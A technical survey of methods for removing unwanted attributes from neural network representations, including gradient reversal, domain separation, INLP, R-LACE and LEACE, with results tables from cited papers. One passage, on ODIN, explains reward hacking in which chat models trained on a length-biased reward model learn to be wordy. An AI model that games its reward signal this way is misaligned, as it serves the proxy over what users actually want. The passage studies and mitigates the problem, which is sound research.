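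Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested for this problem on tweets. They trained small recurrent networks to predict either a tweet's sentiment, judged by its emojis, or whether it mentioned another user. They trained the adversary to predict the tweet author's race, gender or age group. Each dataset had about 160,000 training tweets, balanced so that guessing would give 50% accuracy. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary.

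| Main task | Attribute | New classifier after ordinary training | New classifier after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversaries ended at around 50% accuracy. In the first row, the adversary was at 49.0%, while the new classifier reached 56.0%. A new classifier reached 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Measured by accuracy above chance, adversarial training removed about 59% of the leakage in the first row but only 16% of the leakage about gender.

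The race labels make this a hard test because a model inferred them from location and the words in the tweets. But the gender and age labels came from people's profiles, and they showed the same pattern.

Making the adversary stronger helped only up to a point. With five adversaries at once, the new classifier's accuracy on race fell to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn the main task. With a λ of 5, the sentiment network never did better than chance. Larger adversaries helped on only some tasks.

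Elazar and Goldberg also checked whether the encoder had merely memorized how to hide the attribute in its training tweets, and found that it had not, because new classifiers could recover the attribute from those tweets too. Most of the leakage came through the recurrent layer. Some may have come from rare words, whose vectors receive few updates. Tweets whose authors' race was consistently recoverable contained rarer words than tweets on which the classifiers disagreed.

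### Features that correlate with the task

An adversary can predict a feature better than chance even when the encoder doesn't represent it separately, because the feature may correlate with the main task's labels. Suppose 80% of positive tweets come from one group and 80% of negative tweets come from the other. If an encoder represents only sentiment, and does so perfectly, a classifier can still guess the group with 80% accuracy. The encoder could lower this to 50% only by removing the sentiment information. Elazar and Goldberg avoided this problem by training and testing their new classifiers on balanced data, even when the main task's data were skewed.

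Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that this kind of correlation can make the training itself go wrong. They compare an encoder that uses only task features with one that also uses the unwanted feature. Under their assumptions, the adversary is equally accurate on both, but the encoder with the unwanted feature gives the main classifier a wider margin (more distance between its decision boundary and the nearest examples), so training favors that encoder.

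The proof assumes that the lower layers are frozen and the layers above them are linear, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments without these restrictions. One task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Words such as "no" and "never" are more common in contradictions, so a classifier can rely on them instead of on what the sentences mean. Adversarial training reduced this reliance, but a substantial amount remained. On two Twitter tasks, with gender and race as the unwanted features, it made no significant difference.

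Kumar and colleagues found that adversarial training could even make a classifier start relying on negation words when it had not done so before. The adversary had probably learned to predict negation from task features that correlated with it, so the encoder hid those features and then needed others to replace them.

They also point out that a network can represent a feature without using it. If a new classifier can recover gender, the information is available, but it may not affect any decision. They suggest that a developer who only wants fair decisions may do better to constrain the predictions than the internal values.

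### A game that spirals outward

Unlike ordinary training, adversarial training has no single loss that every part of the network reduces. In a simple example with two numbers, w and v, one player changes w to make the product wv smaller, and the other changes v to make it larger. The number w could stand for how strongly the encoder expresses a feature, and v for how much the adversary relies on it. The equilibrium is w = 0 and v = 0, where the feature is gone and the adversary ignores it.

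With simultaneous steps of size 0.1, the updates are

w ← w − 0.1·v

v ← v + 0.1·w

Starting from (1, 0), the first two steps lead to (1, 0.1) and then (0.99, 0.2). The squared distance from the equilibrium is w² + v², and substituting the updates shows that each step multiplies it by 1 + 0.1² = 1.01. After 100 steps, the distance has grown by a factor of √(1.01¹⁰⁰), or about 1.64. The players circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps and move further away with every step.

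The starting point (1, 0) also shows how an adversary's accuracy can mislead. Because v is 0, the adversary can only guess, but the feature is at full strength. The path returns to such a point twice per lap, so a developer who stopped training when the adversary's accuracy reached chance could stop when the feature is strongest.

In *Domain Adversarial Training*, Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022) attribute much of the instability of gradient reversal to this effect. They treat the encoder, task head and adversary as three players in a game and show that ordinary gradient descent converges near an equilibrium only if the learning rate is small enough. The upper limit on the learning rate falls as the circling gets stronger relative to the pull toward the equilibrium.

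Their remedy is a more accurate step. If F is the list of all the players' gradients, each with the sign that player uses, the new rule for the parameters θ is

θ ← θ − (η/2) · (F(θ) + F(θ − η·F(θ)))

The code takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and averages them with the gradients at the starting point. The table shows the distance from the product game's equilibrium after 100 steps of size 0.1, as a multiple of the initial distance. It includes results for both rules, with and without an added pull toward zero equal to 2% of each number's value.

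| Update rule | Product game | With a weak pull toward zero |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient steps | 1.64 | 1.35 |
| Averaged steps | 1.001 | 0.82 |

Averaging nearly stops the outward spiral, but the players converge only if something also pulls them inward. With the weak pull, ordinary steps would converge only at a learning rate below about 0.04.

Acuna and colleagues tested the rule on a network that learned from computer-generated images of objects and had to recognize objects in real images. Accuracy with gradient reversal rose from 71.7% to 73.8%. With a newer adversarial method, it rose from 72.9% to 76.4%, and training took 10,500 steps instead of 29,500. Each step with the new rule needs two gradient computations, so computation fell by less than the number of steps. They also raised the learning rate, which the new rule is meant to allow, and changed the batch size in the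 gradient reversal test.

In Acuna and colleagues' tests on digits, Adam was the least stable of the standard optimizers and plain gradient descent was the most stable. Extra-gradient, an established method for games that also takes a trial step, could not train at learning rates above 0.006 and did worse than gradient descent. All these results concern accuracy on the new images. Acuna and colleagues did not report whether a new classifier could still tell the two collections apart, and stable training can still produce an encoder that hides the feature from only one kind of adversary.

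### Penalties without an adversary

A developer can avoid the game by replacing the adversary with a fixed formula. Bousmalis, Trigeorgis and colleagues (2016), in *Domain Separation Networks*, give each collection of images a private encoder, in addition to an encoder that both collections share. A decoder must rebuild each image from the sum of the shared and private outputs, while the classifier receives only the shared output. The training loss is

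L_task + α·L_rebuild + β·L_difference + γ·L_similarity

L_similarity makes the shared outputs for the two collections resemble each other, and L_difference keeps the shared and private outputs distinct. To compute L_difference for each collection, the code multiplies every number in the shared output by every number in the private output, sums each product over the batch, and adds up the squares of these sums.

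The private encoders resemble removable parameters because the finished classifier doesn't need them. But every image trains the shared encoder with a coefficient of 1, and only the penalties discourage it from learning features specific to one collection.

Bousmalis and colleagues got their best results with gradient reversal as L_similarity. Accuracy on digits blended into photographs was 83.2%, compared with 77.4% for gradient reversal alone. When the network was adapted from house numbers to handwritten digits, accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 70.7%. The gain was less than 1 percentage point on two other pairs of datasets.

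*Unsupervised Multi-Target Domain Adaptation* (2018) argues that L_difference may be too weak to stop the same information from appearing in both outputs. For example, if a shared number is −1, 0 and 1 on three images and a private number is its square, or 1, 0 and 1, the products add up to 0. There is then no penalty, even though the private number can be calculated from the shared one.

*ODIN* (2024) uses a similar penalty to reduce a common form of reward hacking. Companies often train chat models with a reward model, a network that learns from human ratings to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Raters tend to favor longer answers, so the reward model learns to reward length, and the chat model learns to be wordy.

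ODIN gives the reward model two outputs, or heads, one for quality and one for length. Their sum has to predict the raters' choices, so the length head can account for the preference for long answers. An added loss steers each head to its role:

|ρ(quality reward, length)| − ρ(length reward, length)

Here ρ is the correlation across a batch, which runs from −1 to 1. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality reward has no correlation with length and the length reward has a correlation of 1 with length. The developer then discards the length head and trains the chat model on the quality reward alone.

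ODIN almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length. A simpler alternative is to subtract a fixed amount of reward for each token during reinforcement learning. This also improved the tradeoff between length and quality, as judged by another language model, but less than ODIN did, although the penalty was tested in fewer runs. A fixed penalty is difficult to use partly because the relationship between reward and length changes as training changes the chat model's answers.

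ODIN is also vulnerable to such changes. Suppose the quality reward peaks at 200 words and falls off equally on both sides. Its correlation with length could be zero on the reward model's training data. But if the chat model's answers are mostly shorter than 200 words, their reward rises with length, and reinforcement learning will push the model toward longer answers. The two heads also use the same internal values, so deleting the length head does not remove information about length from the network.

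### Erasing a direction

The hard counterpart to these penalties is to delete the feature from the internal values with a projection. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute and removes the direction that the classifier uses. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, each list of internal values h becomes

h − (w · h)·w

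The classifier now gets the same value for everyone. A new classifier can often still predict the attribute from another direction, so INLP repeats the process until new linear classifiers no longer can.

Kumar and colleagues show that INLP can make a fair classifier unfair when the attribute correlates with the task. Suppose the internal values are (profession, gender), and a fair classifier uses only the first number. The ideal direction to remove is (0, 1). But if the gender classifier also uses profession, INLP might remove (0.6, 0.8) instead. Two people with the values (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the same profession score. After the projection, their values are (−0.8, 0.6) and (2.08, −1.56), so the classifier now treats them differently because of their gender.

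In experiments on synthetic text, repeated projection eventually reduced a fair classifier to guessing. Stopping early did not solve the problem. In one case, by the time main-task accuracy began to drop, the classifier already relied on the unwanted feature more than it had before the first projection.

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) introduces R-LACE, which chooses the direction more carefully by looking for the projection that gives the best linear classifier the highest loss. A projection keeps or deletes each direction entirely, and gradient methods handle such discrete choices badly. R-LACE therefore optimizes over matrices that can shrink a direction by any factor between 0 and 1, then rounds the result to a true projection.

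The rounding is essential because a linear classifier can undo any scaling that isn't exactly zero. If a matrix shrinks the gender direction to a tenth of its size, the classifier can multiply its weight by ten and recover all the information. Adam's rescaling similarly undoes a small coefficient unless it is exactly zero.

Ravfogel and colleagues compared this kind of erasure with gradient reversal on BERT, a language model, which they trained to predict people's professions from short biographies. The last column shows the difference between men and women in how often the model correctly recognized their profession.

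| Method | Gender accuracy of a new classifier | Profession accuracy | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.9% | 85.1% | 0.123 |
| Gradient reversal, linear adversary | 99.2% | 84.9% | 0.124 |
| Gradient reversal, adversary with a hidden layer | 99.6% | 84.9% | 0.128 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 93.5% | 85.1% | 0.122 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.0% | 85.0% | 0.113 |
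| R-LACE, 1 direction | 54.6% | 85.1% | 0.117 |
| Always guessing the larger group | 53.5% | 30.0% | – |

The adversaries' accuracy fell close to chance during training, yet new classifiers recovered gender almost perfectly. R-LACE brought such classifiers' accuracy close to chance by removing a single direction, with almost no loss of accuracy on professions. But the gap between men and women hardly changed under any method, which fits Kumar and colleagues' point that a model containing information is different from the model using it.

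### LEACE and its limits

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the optimization R-LACE uses to find its direction with a formula. It proves that no linear classifier can predict an attribute from the internal values with a lower loss than the best constant guess if and only if every group has the same average internal values, which is equivalent to zero covariance between the values and the attribute. This result holds for any convex loss, including cross-entropy.

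The theorem helps explain an earlier result. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection, which removes the difference between the two groups' averages, hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed other information less.

LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the values as little as possible:

x − W⁺·P·W·(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average. W rescales the values so that every direction has equal variance, P picks out the part that varies with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For an attribute with two groups, this removes at most one direction.

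On the biographies, with BERT's own weights frozen, LEACE lowered profession accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and the gap between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the profession classifier on the erased values raised accuracy to 78.1%, but it also raised the gap to 0.158. The erasure was still in place, so the classifier must have used other information that correlated with gender within professions. This is possible because averages that are equal across all biographies can still differ within a single profession, such as nursing.

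Even a linear score can reveal which group someone belongs to after the two groups' averages match. Suppose the score is 0 for everyone in one group, and in the other it is 3 for a quarter of people and −1 for the rest. Both averages are 0, but a random member of the first group scores higher than a random member of the second 75% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point about AUROC, a common measure of how well a score ranks people.

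More importantly, the guarantee covers only linear classifiers. For example, one group might have the values (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the other (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with each pair equally common within its group. Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing, but a network with one hidden layer can learn to tell them apart because the product of the two numbers is 1 for the first group and −1 for the second. After Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from a set of word vectors, linear classifiers' accuracy at predicting gender fell to about 50%, but non-linear classifiers still exceeded 90%.

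*Shielded Representations* (2023) addresses this by following the gradients of a neural classifier instead of a linear one, which gives each example its own projection. But *LEACE* notes that earlier attempts at non-linear erasure worked only against the type of classifier they were designed for. It conjectures that no practical method can block every non-linear classifier without destroying other information, unless the developer knows in detail how the data was generated.

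### Projection during training

Later layers of a deep network are non-linear, so erasing a feature from one layer may not keep it out of the output. *LEACE* describes concept scrubbing, which erases the feature at each layer in turn, fitting each eraser to activations that the earlier erasers have already changed. Scrubbing linear part-of-speech information from the language model LLaMA-7B raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Deleting the same number of random directions had no effect, so the increase came from losing the part-of-speech information.

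Concept ablation fine-tuning, a 2025 method, applies projections while a language model is still learning, whereas those erasers acted on finished models. The developer identifies directions in the model's internal values that represent an unwanted concept, removes them during fine-tuning, and restores them for normal use. The aim is for the model to learn the new task without relying on the concept.

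The backward pass goes through the same projection, so the gradient passed down has no component along a deleted direction. The separation is therefore hard, but only for that direction. Gradients along the remaining directions still reach the lower layers and can change how strongly those layers express the concept along the deleted direction. The change takes effect once the developer restores that direction.

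If the concept helps with the task, the layers below the projection can also learn to represent it along a different direction, which a fixed projection would not remove. Refitting the projection during training would remove that direction too, but the network could still learn a non-linear code like the one with the products of 1 and −1. *LEACE* leaves open whether gradient descent would find such codes.

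Projecting a concept out of the inputs to every transformer block in a trained language model leaves the embedding parameters unchanged, so anyone who can edit the model can switch off the projections and get the concept back. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) instead looks for features of the unwanted concept in the token embeddings and edits them there. It aims to reduce the model to guessing on questions about a subject such as Harry Potter while preserving its other knowledge.
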